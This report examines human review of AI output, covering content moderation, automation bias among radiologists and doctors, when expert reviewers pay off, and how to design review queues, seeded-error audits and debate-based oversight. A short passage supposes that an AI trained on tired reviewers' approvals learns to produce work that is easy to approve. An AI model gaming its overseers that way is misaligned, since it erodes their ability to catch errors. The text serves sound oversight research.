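*AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi and colleagues, 2025) compared the cost and accuracy of AI models and human reviewers on 1,500 clips, which were either short videos or the opening minutes of longer ones. The researchers work for Zefr, which helps advertisers avoid appearing next to unsuitable content. The models and reviewers had to identify three kinds of video: those involving drugs, alcohol or tobacco; those involving death, injury or war; and children's content.

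| | Professional reviewers | Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | $974 | $28 |
| Cost per video | 65 cents | 2 cents |
| Share of unsuitable videos found | 97% | 95% |
| Share of flags that were correct | 98% | 87% |

These rates imply roughly 40 mistakes by the reviewers and 160 by the model, so the reviewers cost about $8 for each mistake they avoided. That may be too much for an advertiser to pay to keep an advert away from a video about beer, but it would be cheap for a post that threatens someone's life.

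Over half of the test videos were unsuitable. On an ordinary feed, where far fewer would be, the model would raise many more false alarms for each correct flag. If 100 videos in 10,000 were unsuitable, the same error rates would produce 95 correct flags and about 1,700 false ones. The comparison may overstate the reviewers' accuracy, which was measured by having a senior colleague check a sample of their work.

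Gemini 2.0 is now an old model, and newer ones may make fewer mistakes. Some errors in the study still show what kind of knowledge the task needs. All the models misclassified a Japanese video about caffeine addiction as drug content, and two labelled a "grass dealer", who sold lawn care, as a drug dealer. But a human reviewer failed to recognise a fictional serial killer whom all the models identified correctly.

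More recent benchmarks suggest that platforms don't need the most expensive model for every post. *GMP* (2026), which tests models on posts that break several rules and on rules that change, found that GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet tended to score near the top but were slow and costly. Cheaper models could handle most routine posts. A platform could therefore send doubtful posts to a better model before sending them to a person, which would shorten the queue further.

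Meta says its newer systems are already better than its moderators. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) reports that in tests Meta described in November, the systems made 13% fewer enforcement mistakes than people and found 10% more violations. For adult sexual solicitation, Meta (2026) claims that AI found twice as many violations as its review teams and made over 60% fewer mistakes.

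An average like this can hide worse results for some users. Suppose moderators make 100 mistakes, 80 in widely spoken languages and 20 in less common ones. If AI makes 60 and 27 respectively, it makes 13% fewer mistakes overall but 35% more in the less common languages. Meta could show whether this is happening by publishing results for each language and type of content.

### Staffing cuts at Meta and TikTok

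In March 2026 Meta announced it would rely less on outside companies for moderation as its AI systems improved. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names Accenture as one of these companies. Meta said the new systems were more accurate and worked in languages spoken by 98% of people online, while its earlier tools covered about 80 languages. People would still handle the most serious decisions, such as appeals over disabled accounts and reports to the police.

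By June, AI was doing half of Meta's content review, according to *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026). Meta wants AI to do over 90% of reviews for some types of content by the end of the year, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which draws on the Financial Times. Hutchinson's headline may therefore overstate the plan. The Financial Times expected the change to save billions of dollars a year. Meta says its reason is quality, not cost.

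Meta employees describe the results differently. In Guardian interviews summarised by Dupré, they said that some "skeleton teams" had only half or two-thirds of their former staff, that the AI often missed nuance, particularly outside English, and that users found it harder to get mistakes corrected. Meta denies that enforcement depends on politics and says users can appeal. The staff accounts are anecdotes and Meta's figures come from its own tests, so neither is conclusive evidence of how well the system works. Both could be true if the AI does better on common violations and worse on unusual ones.

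Meta has overestimated how much work AI could take over in other parts of the company. *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months* (Stan, 2026) reports that Meta considered cutting some teams by up to 60%, then cancelled a second round of layoffs when its AI agents did less than it had hoped.

TikTok has also cut its number of moderators by 41%, from 6,354 in October 2024 to 3,738, according to Shopifreaks' *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* (2026). The cut came before 2026, and TikTok has added 64 moderators since the second half of 2025. The number of EU users per moderator rose from about 27,000 at the end of 2024 to about 51,000 in the first half of 2026.

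TikTok's reported accuracy for its automated systems fell from 99.1% in late 2024 to 97.6% a year later, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok’s latest EU report reveals content removals and user growth*. That would mean the error rate nearly tripled. But the EU introduced a common reporting template between the two reports, so TikTok may have changed how it counts errors. The decline is a reason to investigate the cuts, but it doesn't show that they caused more mistakes.

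Regulators have little direct control over staffing, since the DSA doesn't set a minimum number of moderators. The Act does require the largest platforms to publish yearly risk assessments and outside audits. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, describe these documents as legalistic and often hard to understand. An auditor could use them to ask whether the remaining staff can cover each language. The European Commission issued its first fine under the Act in December 2025, charging X €120 million for breaking transparency rules.

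### Pay, turnover and psychological harm

Platforms have kept the cost of human review down partly by outsourcing it to places with lower wages. Dupré notes that Meta used moderators in Kenya employed by Sama, a contractor that critics have called a "sweatshop" because of its low pay and treatment of staff. Because the contractor employs the people who know the work best, a platform may lose their knowledge when it ends the contract.

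Turnover adds to the cost of each decision. Suppose it costs $5,000 to hire and train a moderator, who then reviews 170,000 posts a year. At $20 an hour and 100 posts an hour, her wages come to 20 cents a post. Hiring and training add three cents if she stays for a year and six cents if she leaves after six months. A new moderator will probably also make more mistakes, which this calculation leaves out.

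Moderators may spend the working day looking at violence and abuse, and Levi and colleagues cite research documenting harm to their well-being. A platform can limit the exposure with breaks and counselling, but these cost money. If moderators spend one paid hour of each eight-hour shift away from the queue, the wage cost per post rises from 20 to about 23 cents. Without such support, moderators and their families bear more of the burden.

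Reducing this harm is one of the best arguments for automation. Meta says AI is well suited to repetitive reviews of graphic content. A person shouldn't have to watch the same beheading video repeatedly if software can recognise copies of it. But the moderators who remain will still prepare reports to the police, which probably involve some of the worst material, and they may see fewer harmless posts in between.

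### Whether AI leaves only the hard cases

An expert moderator needs to know the language and its slang, local politics and the platform's rules. Unlike doctors and lawyers, moderators don't need a licence, and the industry has no standard career path from beginner to specialist. Many people outside the industry have some of the necessary knowledge. An Estonian journalist may understand a comment from Tallinn better than a moderator who has worked in English for ten years, but would still have to learn the platform's definition of hate speech.

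People who know the language can still disagree about which posts are hateful. Tonneau and colleagues recruited native or near-native speakers who knew the local context, and trained them to classify tweets as hateful, offensive or neutral under Twitter's rules. Their agreement was 0.50 on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, and it ranged from 0.36 for Spanish to 0.65 for Turkish. Some of the disagreement probably came from carelessness, which a specialist can correct. Some probably came from posts that the rules don't clearly cover, and fixing that requires rewriting the rules.

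If AI handles the easy posts, the remaining ones will be harder on average. Suppose five posts in every 100 are hard and take five minutes each, while the others take 20 seconds. If AI handles 90 of the easy posts, half of the remaining ten are hard. Moderators have 90% fewer posts to review, but the work takes only 53% less time. A company that cut its staff by 90% would leave the remaining moderators with less than a quarter of the time they need.

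In practice, AI doesn't divide the work this neatly. In the queue that Tonneau and colleagues studied, most posts would be harmless, and many would be merely rude. Some hard posts never reach a person because the software misclassifies them with high confidence. If a platform reviewed only the posts its AI classified with low confidence, that queue would therefore require fewer specialists than the platform should have.

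Automation probably increases the share of work that needs specialists, although neither Tonneau and colleagues nor Levi and colleagues compared specialists with front-line moderators. Platforms can recruit people who already know a country's language and politics, so they should be able to train a specialist much faster than a hospital can train a radiologist. They will find it harder to replace people who remember how earlier disputes were settled, especially if those people worked for a contractor that has since lost the work.

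According to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*, Meta trained its moderation models partly on reviewers' past decisions in appeals. If fewer people decide appeals, later models will have fewer recent human decisions to learn from, even as slang and politics change.

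## Choosing the reviewer: when a domain expert is needed

Most reviews include some checks that need years of training and others that need almost none. An organisation that separates them can pay expert wages only for the checks that need an expert.

### Four kinds of check

This table sorts checks by the knowledge they require.

| Check | Law | Medicine | Moderation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the output against a source | Do the quoted words appear in the decision? | Does the date of diagnosis match the record? | Is the video a copy of one the platform has banned? |
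| Apply a mechanical rule | Is the brief within the court's page limit? | Is the dose above the listed maximum for the patient's weight? | Is the user's stated age below the minimum? |
| Judge quality | Does the decision support the argument? | Does the treatment suit this patient? | Is the comment an insult or a joke? |
| Notice what is absent | Is the leading case missing? | Is a symptom missing from the note? | Does the clip leave out words that change its meaning? |

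A careful non-expert can usually check output against a source or apply a written rule, because an expert has already chosen the source or written the rule. In law, errors often get through for reasons other than a lack of expertise. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes a court filing that cited invented cases. A clerk could have found the fakes by searching a legal database, but the lawyer who filed it and the trial court both missed them. The court relied on the invented cases in its order, which an appeal court later threw out.

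Finding harmful omissions in an AI summary of a medical record takes more expertise than finding invented content. *Flow-by-Flow* cites research that found invented content in 1.47% of cases and omissions in 3.45%. A clerk could find the inventions by comparing each statement with the record. But any summary leaves out most of the record, so finding a harmful omission requires knowing which facts matter. Suppose a summary correctly copies from an old note that a patient takes a blood thinner, but leaves out yesterday's note stopping it. The summary is dangerous even though every statement in it has a source. A doctor can write a checklist that lets a clerk catch some omissions, with items such as "list every drug stopped this week", but it will only cover omissions she can foresee.

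Content moderators often need local knowledge to notice that something has been left out. Suppose a clip shows a man saying that an ethnic minority should leave the country. Anyone can check whether the clip matches a banned video. But if the man is a reporter and the clip starts just after he says he is quoting a politician, a moderator needs to recognise him or the quotation to see that something is missing.

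Matching a claim to its source also needs an expert when the source has to prove the claim, not just contain the same words. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested this with 46 physicians working in dermatology. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, then saw an AI's answer with the passages it cited. The physicians rated whether each passage supported the AI's answer and could then change their own.

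In 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong. Physicians who found no support for the AI's answer in the cited passages kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases, while those who thought a passage supported the AI kept theirs in 8 of 23. No passage could have supported a wrong answer, but a passage about the right disease or drug can look as if it does. The numbers are small, and the researchers didn't randomly vary the quality of the citations. Still, if doctors confuse a relevant passage with proof, a clerk shouldn't have to judge whether a passage supports the AI's answer.

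### Experts and novices given wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale. Each image came with a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which encouraged the radiologists to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows the share of mammograms that each group rated correctly.

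| Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The right-hand column shows the catch rate. The most experienced group averaged more than 15 years of practice, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), and caught more than twice as many wrong suggestions as the novices. But they still missed over half. Dratsch called it surprising that wrong suggestions misled experts too.

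If the AI were wrong 5% of the time, these rates would give the novices an overall accuracy of about 77% and the experts about 80%, a difference a manager could easily overlook.

The experiment probably exaggerates how often radiologists miss errors in practice. Nearly a third of the suggestions in the main set were wrong, and no patient depended on the answer. The radiologists also never rated the images without suggestions, so some of the images with wrong suggestions may have been hard to rate anyway.

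Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, had nine radiologists look for aneurysms (weak bulges in an artery) on 20 brain scans, with and without a commercial AI product. Without AI, the three novices rated 19 of 30 spots as certainly clear. When the software wrongly flagged the same spots, they rated only seven as certainly clear and recommended 21 follow-up MRI scans instead of nine. The three most experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as certainly clear both times.

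However, the software also raised the share of aneurysms that novices found from 69% to 100%, even as they got worse at rejecting false alarms. A hospital could reasonably have juniors read scans with this software if a senior colleague checked what they flagged. But Kim and colleagues chose scans in which the software had made correct findings or raised false alarms, so their results provide little evidence about whether anyone would notice an aneurysm that it missed.

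Noticing what the AI missed is hard even for qualified readers. Sánchez describes an experiment with ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service. On cancers that the AI failed to flag, their median detection rate was 71% without AI and 39% with it. The study was small and its set of cases included unusually many AI errors, but it suggests that an expert may not use her expertise when the software flags nothing.

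Teaching people about AI doesn't reliably solve this either. Sánchez also reports a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI-literacy course. Half could consult unaltered advice from a language model, and the other half could consult advice with serious errors planted in three of six cases. The second group reasoned less accurately. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants consulted the model, GPT-4o. Since everyone had taken the course, the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

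Expertise probably matters most when an answer is hard to check. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that juniors and non-specialists agree with wrong AI output more often, and that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to check.

### Doctors with a language model, and the model alone

Experts also turn down good advice. The best-known example is a trial from late 2023, before today's models, reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024). Fifty US doctors had an hour to diagnose up to six written cases, and half the doctors had access to GPT-4. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Neither senior doctors nor residents gained significantly.

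Later trials found larger gains. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, used a customised GPT-4 that compared its diagnosis with the doctor's and criticised both. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports a trial with 58 doctors in Pakistan who had been trained to use language models. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, tested GPT-5 on difficult kidney cases.

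| Trial | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues | 75% | 82–85% | 87–90% |
| *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* | 42.6% | 71.4% | about 83% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |

The trials used different cases and scoring, so scores can be compared only within a row. Doctors with AI clearly outscored those without it in the three later trials, but the two-point difference in Goh and colleagues' trial could be due to chance. The AI alone scored highest in every row, though its lead over doctors with AI in Everett and colleagues' trial was also small enough to be due to chance. In Bentegeac and colleagues' trial, the unaided doctors had no reference sources to use in place of the AI, which may have made the gain from AI look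 larger.

The kidney trial also shows why the doctors fell short of the model. In 178 cases, the doctor's first answer was wrong and GPT-5's suggestion was right, but the doctors corrected only 85 of these answers. They rarely abandoned a correct answer for a wrong suggestion, doing so for just one of 69 initially correct answers. The 69 appear to include cases where GPT-5 was also right, so this figure doesn't measure how often doctors caught the model's errors.

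Doctors may be easier to mislead in a live conversation. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 family doctors spoke with simulated patients. An assistant built on GPT-4o raised the share of consultations in which they listed the right diagnosis from 62.3% to 74.6%. When its main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis 56% of the time, compared with 39% for doctors who couldn't, though that difference could be due to chance.

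### When an expert's override lowers accuracy

In an essay in the journal JAMA, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argue that once AI consistently outperforms doctors at a task, having a doctor correct it is likely to make the results worse. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) summarises the essay.

The main evidence in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) is a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments. When people were better than the AI at a task, combining the two beat the people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 standard deviations.

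Suppose an AI gets five cases in 100 wrong, a doctor working alone gets 20 wrong, and their errors are unrelated. If the doctor always went with her own answer, she would fix four of the AI's five errors but get 19 of the other 95 cases wrong. She would be right in only about one in six of their disagreements. To improve on the AI, she has to recognise which disagreements to act on, so that she fixes more errors than she adds.

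Her errors may also overlap with the AI's. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) argues that a second reader adds safety only if the clinician and the model fail on different cases. If both tend to misdiagnose the same rare diseases, the doctor may fix only one or two of the five errors. A hospital can check this by having doctors diagnose a sample of cases without AI and counting how often they are right where the AI is wrong.

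The essay's case is limited because most of its evidence comes from simulated cases, which give the AI tidy information and usually have one right answer. Two of its authors also have a financial interest in medical AI. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI. An average score counts every error equally, so a doctor who adds a few harmless errors but stops a fatal one could lower the score and still be worth having.

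The argument also applies mainly to judgements of quality. A clerk who finds that a quoted case doesn't exist is right no matter how capable the model is. As models improve, the reason to have experts second-guess their diagnoses therefore weakens more than the reason to have someone check their sources.

Where judgement is the issue, an organisation can limit which cases the expert decides. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes a talk by Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School about a study of 227 radiologists. The AI outperformed 78% of them on one standard measure, but seeing its results did not improve their performance on average, because they gave its output too little weight. Rajpurkar proposed letting the AI read the cases it is confident about and leaving the rest to clinicians. As with moderation queues, this works only if the AI's confidence is a good guide to its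 accuracy, so someone would still need to audit the cases the AI handles.

### Helping non-experts judge expert work

AI might also let cheaper reviewers do work that now needs an expert. In one method, *debate*, two AI models argue for different answers and a reviewer decides which has the better case. The idea is that a reviewer who couldn't find a flaw alone may recognise it once the opposing model points it out.

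In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues tested whether debate between AI models helps people judge answers they can't check themselves. People answered questions about stories they weren't allowed to read, while the models could read and quote them. The judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% when they had neither the story nor a debate. But these judges lacked only the text, whereas a clerk who reviews a treatment plan can read all of it but lacks the training to assess it. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues used weaker AI models as judges. Debate helped when the judge couldn't see the text, but the results were mixed on tasks such as maths and coding, where the judge had all the information.

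A second method is to have an AI write a critique. In one group of Everett and colleagues' trial, doctors answered first, and the model then set out where it agreed and disagreed with them. Their scores rose from 75% to 82%. But the model seemed to be influenced by the doctors' answers, despite instructions to analyse the case independently first. An AI that sees the reviewer's answer before writing its critique may therefore repeat the reviewer's mistake. The participants were doctors, so the result doesn't show that a critique would help someone without medical training.

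The nearest evidence on non-specialists comes from *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026), in which nine primary care physicians wrote plans for patients, then revised them after reading an AI's recommendations. In specialist cases, the share of guideline recommendations their plans contained rose from 30.2% to 60.4%. Across all cases, it rose from 50.5% to 70.0%. Most of the gaps in the original plans were omissions, such as a missing test or safety check, so an AI-written list can help a generalist notice what a plan is missing. But the scoring rewarded thoroughness, so a doctor could score well by accepting nearly everything, including tests the patient didn't need.

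Non-experts may also not realise that they need help. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes produced work with hidden defects. Those who missed the defects were often highly confident. Some ran generic checks that couldn't have exposed the problem, and others saw evidence of a defect and misread it. A useful aid would have to tell the reviewer which test to run and what a bad result looks like. Working that out is the hardest part of the review, and it takes an expert or a very reliable AI.

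### What an expert's extra catches are worth

Suppose an AI gets 5% of items wrong, so 1,000 items contain 50 errors. An expert who charges $6 an item and catches 80% of errors would find 40 of them for $6,000. A non-expert who charges $1 an item and catches 20% would find ten for $1,000.

The non-expert has the lower cost per error caught, $100 against $150. But the expert catches 30 more errors for an extra $5,000, or about $167 each, so she is the better buy once a missed error costs more than that. In general, the break-even point is:

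(expert's cost − non-expert's cost) ÷ (AI error rate × difference in catch rates)

This table gives the total cost per 1,000 items, including the errors that get through.

| Cost of a missed error | No review | Non-expert | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80 | $4,000 | $4,200 | $6,800 |
| $130 | $6,500 | $6,200 | $7,300 |
| $500 | $25,000 | $21,000 | $11,000 |

The non-expert is the best choice only when a missed error costs between $100 and $167. Skipping review is cheapest below that range, and the expert is cheapest above it. A company that picked the reviewer with the lowest cost per error caught would hire the non-expert even when a missed error costs $500, which would cost it $10,000 more per 1,000 items than hiring the expert.

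The break-even point depends heavily on the catch rates. It rises from $167 to about $389 if the expert and non-expert catch errors at the rates of the most and least experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment, 45.5% and 19.8%. With the original catch rates but an AI error rate of 1%, it rises to about $833. An aid that let the non-expert catch 50% of errors for $2 an item would raise the original $167 to $267.

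Splitting the work between an expert and a clerk can be cheaper than giving it all to one of them. Suppose an expert's review costs $6 an item, a third of the expert's time goes on matching and mechanical rules, and a clerk can do that part equally well for 50 cents. The split review then costs $4.50 an item and catches the same errors, saving $1,500 per 1,000 items.

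## Arranging the review so that errors are caught

How many errors a qualified reviewer catches depends partly on things the organisation can change, such as which items she is given and how quickly she has to work.

### Why qualified reviewers miss errors

People overlook things they rarely see, which psychologists call the *prevalence effect*. It occurs in radiology and airport baggage screening. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and normal. When one cell in ten was cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of the cancerous ones, even though they knew the proportion. A majority vote of seven students did even worse, because most of the voters made the same mistake. Experts would presumably miss fewer, but if an AI errs once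 in 100 items, its errors are even rarer than the cancerous cells in this experiment.

A language model's wrong answers also tend to be as fluent as its right ones. Sánchez considers it plausible that fluent text makes automation bias worse, but found no study that tested this directly. In a study of AI answers about heart surgery, Leon found that the most common human failure was accepting a flawed answer on first review. In the second round, raters changed about 10% of their ratings on the most important criteria from favourable to unfavourable.

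Time pressure makes careful reading harder. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), having a person approve each decision turns into rubber-stamping when there are many decisions to review.

*Anchoring* is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. In the British experiment where mammogram readers missed more cancers when the AI had missed them, cameras tracked the readers' eyes. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that their gaze settled 0.44 times a second with the AI and 0.47 times without it. That difference seems too small to explain the missed cancers. The readers may have looked at the right places but judged them differently because the AI had flagged nothing.

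Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply Bainbridge's argument to today's AI and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". They also warn of a feedback loop if developers train an AI on its users' approvals, because tired reviewers may teach it to produce work that is easy to approve.

Their position paper assembles evidence and remedies from other research but doesn't test them together. The wider evidence is also limited. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most empirical studies of oversight are controlled tests of artificial checking tasks.

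### Which items to review

An organisation can raise the proportion of errors in a reviewer's queue by choosing which items go into it. In the earlier example, where most of an AI's errors fell in an identifiable tenth of the items, reviewing only that tenth made each error much cheaper to catch. It should also help the reviewer concentrate, since she would meet an error about every 12 items instead of every 100. Someone still has to audit a random sample of the rest, or nobody will notice if errors start to appear there.

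AI agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps, can ask for approval so often that people stop reading the requests. Mitchell and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which actions need approval. An agent might rename files freely but need approval to delete them or pay an invoice. They also suggest grouping related changes, so that the reviewer checks one finished piece of work instead of 40 separate steps.

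### Whether to judge before seeing the AI's answer

Many researchers propose that reviewers record their own answers before seeing the AI's, to prevent anchoring. This is a *cognitive forcing function*, a step that makes people stop and think. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes earlier research in which such steps reduced overreliance on AI, although users often found the most effective ones frustrating.

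Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested the idea on a failing AI. They asked 48 physicians to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. They told the physicians that the AI was 96% accurate, but had edited its suggestions so that 90% were right for the first ten recordings, 60% for the second ten, 50% for the third ten and none for the last ten. Half the physicians saw the suggestion before they listened. The others listened and answered first, then saw the suggestion and could change their answer.

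The physicians' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Every suggestion in the last block was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so the physicians caught 58% of the errors, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

Physicians who judged first scored 52% in that block, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. With 24 people in each group, the margin of error on that gap is about 14 points, so the result is weak evidence that judging first does harm, but it makes a large benefit unlikely.

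The physicians who gave their own answers before seeing the AI's were about as accurate in those first answers throughout. They did worse at the end because they replaced right answers with the AI's wrong ones. They also lost confidence in their own first answers sooner than they lost trust in the AI. Afterwards, only six of the 48 physicians mentioned that the AI had got worse, and only 18 said so when the researchers asked directly about changes.

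Real failures are rarely as sudden or complete as the one in the experiment. Eighteen of the participants counted as physicians were final-year medical students. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with an image from a different recording, as an extra clue that something was wrong. The wrong suggestions may therefore not explain the whole drop.

The "tool to teammate" trial by Everett and colleagues, published in its final form in 2026, tested the same two orders using an AI that was usually right. The table shows both trials, but their scores measure different things and can be compared only within each column.

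| | Heart sounds, last block | Tool to teammate |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 48 | 70 |
| AI alone | 0% | 87–90% |
| Saw the AI's answer first | 65% | 85% |
| Judged first | 52% | 82% |

The three-point difference in the second trial could be due to chance. But doctors who saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that most affect a patient's care. Judging first also took 57 seconds longer per case (688 seconds against 631). Without the participants who hadn't followed the instructions, it took 92 seconds longer (723 against 631), and only this difference was statistically significant. At the illustrative $120 an hour, the extra time costs about $2 to $3 a case.

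Doctors who judged first may have gained less because they pasted their answers in along with the case, and this influenced the AI's answers. In 48% of a sample of these cases, all three of the doctor's diagnoses appeared in the AI's list, compared with 3% when the AI went first. Software could avoid this by producing the AI's answer before the AI receives the reviewer's, and hiding the AI's answer until the reviewer has finished.

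Judging first gave no clear advantage in the heart-sound trial, which mainly tested whether people reject bad advice, or in the other trial, which mainly tested whether they use good advice. It also made little difference in a third experiment, in which six radiologists read mammograms with AI ratings, 30% of which the researchers had altered by one category. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, the readers followed the wrong rating in 36.1% of cases when they saw it before judging the image and 33.9% when they saw it afterwards. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) recommends that accountants record their own estimate first, but calls it an open question whether this reduces harmful reliance or reinforces their own mistakes.

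Recording a reviewer's first answer is still useful because comparing it with the final one shows whether reviewers are abandoning right answers. Schlicker and colleagues found the problem this way. Recording it may also protect the reviewer in court. AJMC (2026) describes a study in which mock jurors considered a radiologist sued for missing a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. When the radiologist had read the scan once, knowing about the flag, 74.7% of jurors sided with the patient. That fell to 52.9% when the radiologist had read it both before and after seeing the AI's result, although the radiologist failed to report the bleed in both versions.

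### How many items an hour

The right pace for a reviewer depends on the check, but reading speed sets an upper limit. At 250 words a minute, a 500-word note takes two minutes to read, so someone who approves 60 such notes an hour can't be reading them in full.

A quota based on average times can leave too little time for the hardest items. In the British mammography experiment, the median reading time was 25 seconds for cases with no AI marks and 34 seconds for those with four or more. A radiologist could read 144 cases an hour at 25 seconds each, but only about 106 at 34 seconds each.

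People also speed up without being told to. AuntMinnieEurope's *Radiology interpretation performance may slip late in sessions* describes a reanalysis of six older studies. In four of them, time per case fell by 9% to 23% over a long session, though it wasn't clear whether this mattered for patients. Mitchell and colleagues recommend compulsory breaks, moving people between tasks, and removing targets that reward volume. An organisation can find how fast its own reviewers should work by varying the pace and measuring how the share of errors they catch changes.

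### What evidence to show

The evidence on screen should help the reviewer see when the AI is wrong. A link to the exact sentence in a patient's record does this better than a confident explanation, which may only make the answer more persuasive.

In the experiment with altered mammogram ratings, the software later also showed heatmaps of the areas that had influenced the AI. The share of wrong ratings that radiologists followed fell by about half, to 17.8% when they saw the AI's rating first and 17.2% when they made their own judgment first. But this was their third time through the same 200 examinations, so familiarity may explain part of the improvement.

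Another option is to hide AI answers that are likely to be wrong. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, gave 259 clinicians written cases of patients with breathing failure. On the decisions where the AI tended to be wrong, the clinicians were right 62% of the time without AI and 50% when they saw its predictions. Accuracy partly recovered when the software hid those predictions and showed a message that the model "defers to you".

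However, the clinicians then left patients who needed treatment untreated more often than they did without AI. They may have taken the missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong. The researchers also used the true diagnoses to choose which predictions to hide, so real software would choose less accurately. A hospital that tries hiding predictions should count missed treatments separately, because they could increase even if average accuracy improves.

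### What happens when the reviewer disagrees

Suppose a reviewer reads 1,000 items that contain 50 errors. She catches 30 of them and wrongly questions 19 correct items. A second reviewer who settles only these 49 disagreements costs little and can correct the false alarms. But she never sees the 20 errors that the first reviewer accepted, and she may wrongly reverse some of the 30 that the first reviewer caught.

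*Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, a study of eye photographs, notes the same limit. To find errors that the AI and the first reviewer share, the organisation can mix some of the items they agreed on into the second reviewer's queue without telling her which they are.

The review process also needs a rule for what happens while a disagreement is being settled, because a hospital can't hold a stroke patient's scan overnight the way a bank can hold a disputed payment. The final decision should not be made by someone who benefits from approval, such as a manager whose team is behind schedule.

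### Planting errors to measure the catch rate

An organisation can measure how many errors its reviewers catch by planting known errors among the items and counting how many they find. Researchers call these *seeded errors* or *canaries*. The most realistic ones to plant are mistakes the AI has actually made. Reviewers should know that the organisation plants errors, but not which items contain them, and someone must remove any planted errors the reviewers miss.

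This table shows what different results from 50 planted errors would mean. The ranges are at 95% confidence.

| Errors caught | Catch rate | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 4–21% |
| 30 | 60% | 46–72% |
| 40 | 80% | 67–89% |
| 50 | 100% | 93–100% |

Fifty planted errors are enough to expose a nominal review, since a good reviewer would almost never catch only five. Ranking good reviewers takes many more. The organisation would need to plant about 290 errors for each reviewer to reliably tell one who catches 80% from one who catches 70%. Fifty errors also give only a rough estimate of how well a reviewer catches a particular kind of error. If ten of the fifty are invented facts and the reviewer catches eight, her true catch rate for invented facts could be anywhere from 49% to 94%.

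The result is more useful when combined with the log of real errors that reviewers corrected. Suppose reviewers catch 40 of the 50 planted errors and correct 12 real errors per 1,000 items. If the real errors are as easy to spot as the planted ones, there were about 15, and three got through. Given the range in the table, that three could be anywhere from about 1.5 to six. But if the real errors are subtler and reviewers catch only 40% of them, there were 30, and 18 got through. The test can't show whether the real errors are subtler, so an expert still needs to audit the reviewed items occasionally.

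Planting errors can also make people more alert. Epping and colleagues ran a field experiment on a platform where 290 people competed for small prizes by labelling blood cells. A third of the images had known answers, and people learned after each of these whether they were right. Of the other images, 20% showed cancerous cells. When the researchers raised the share of cancerous cells among the known images from 20% to 50%, people missed fewer cancerous cells in the other images but raised more false alarms.

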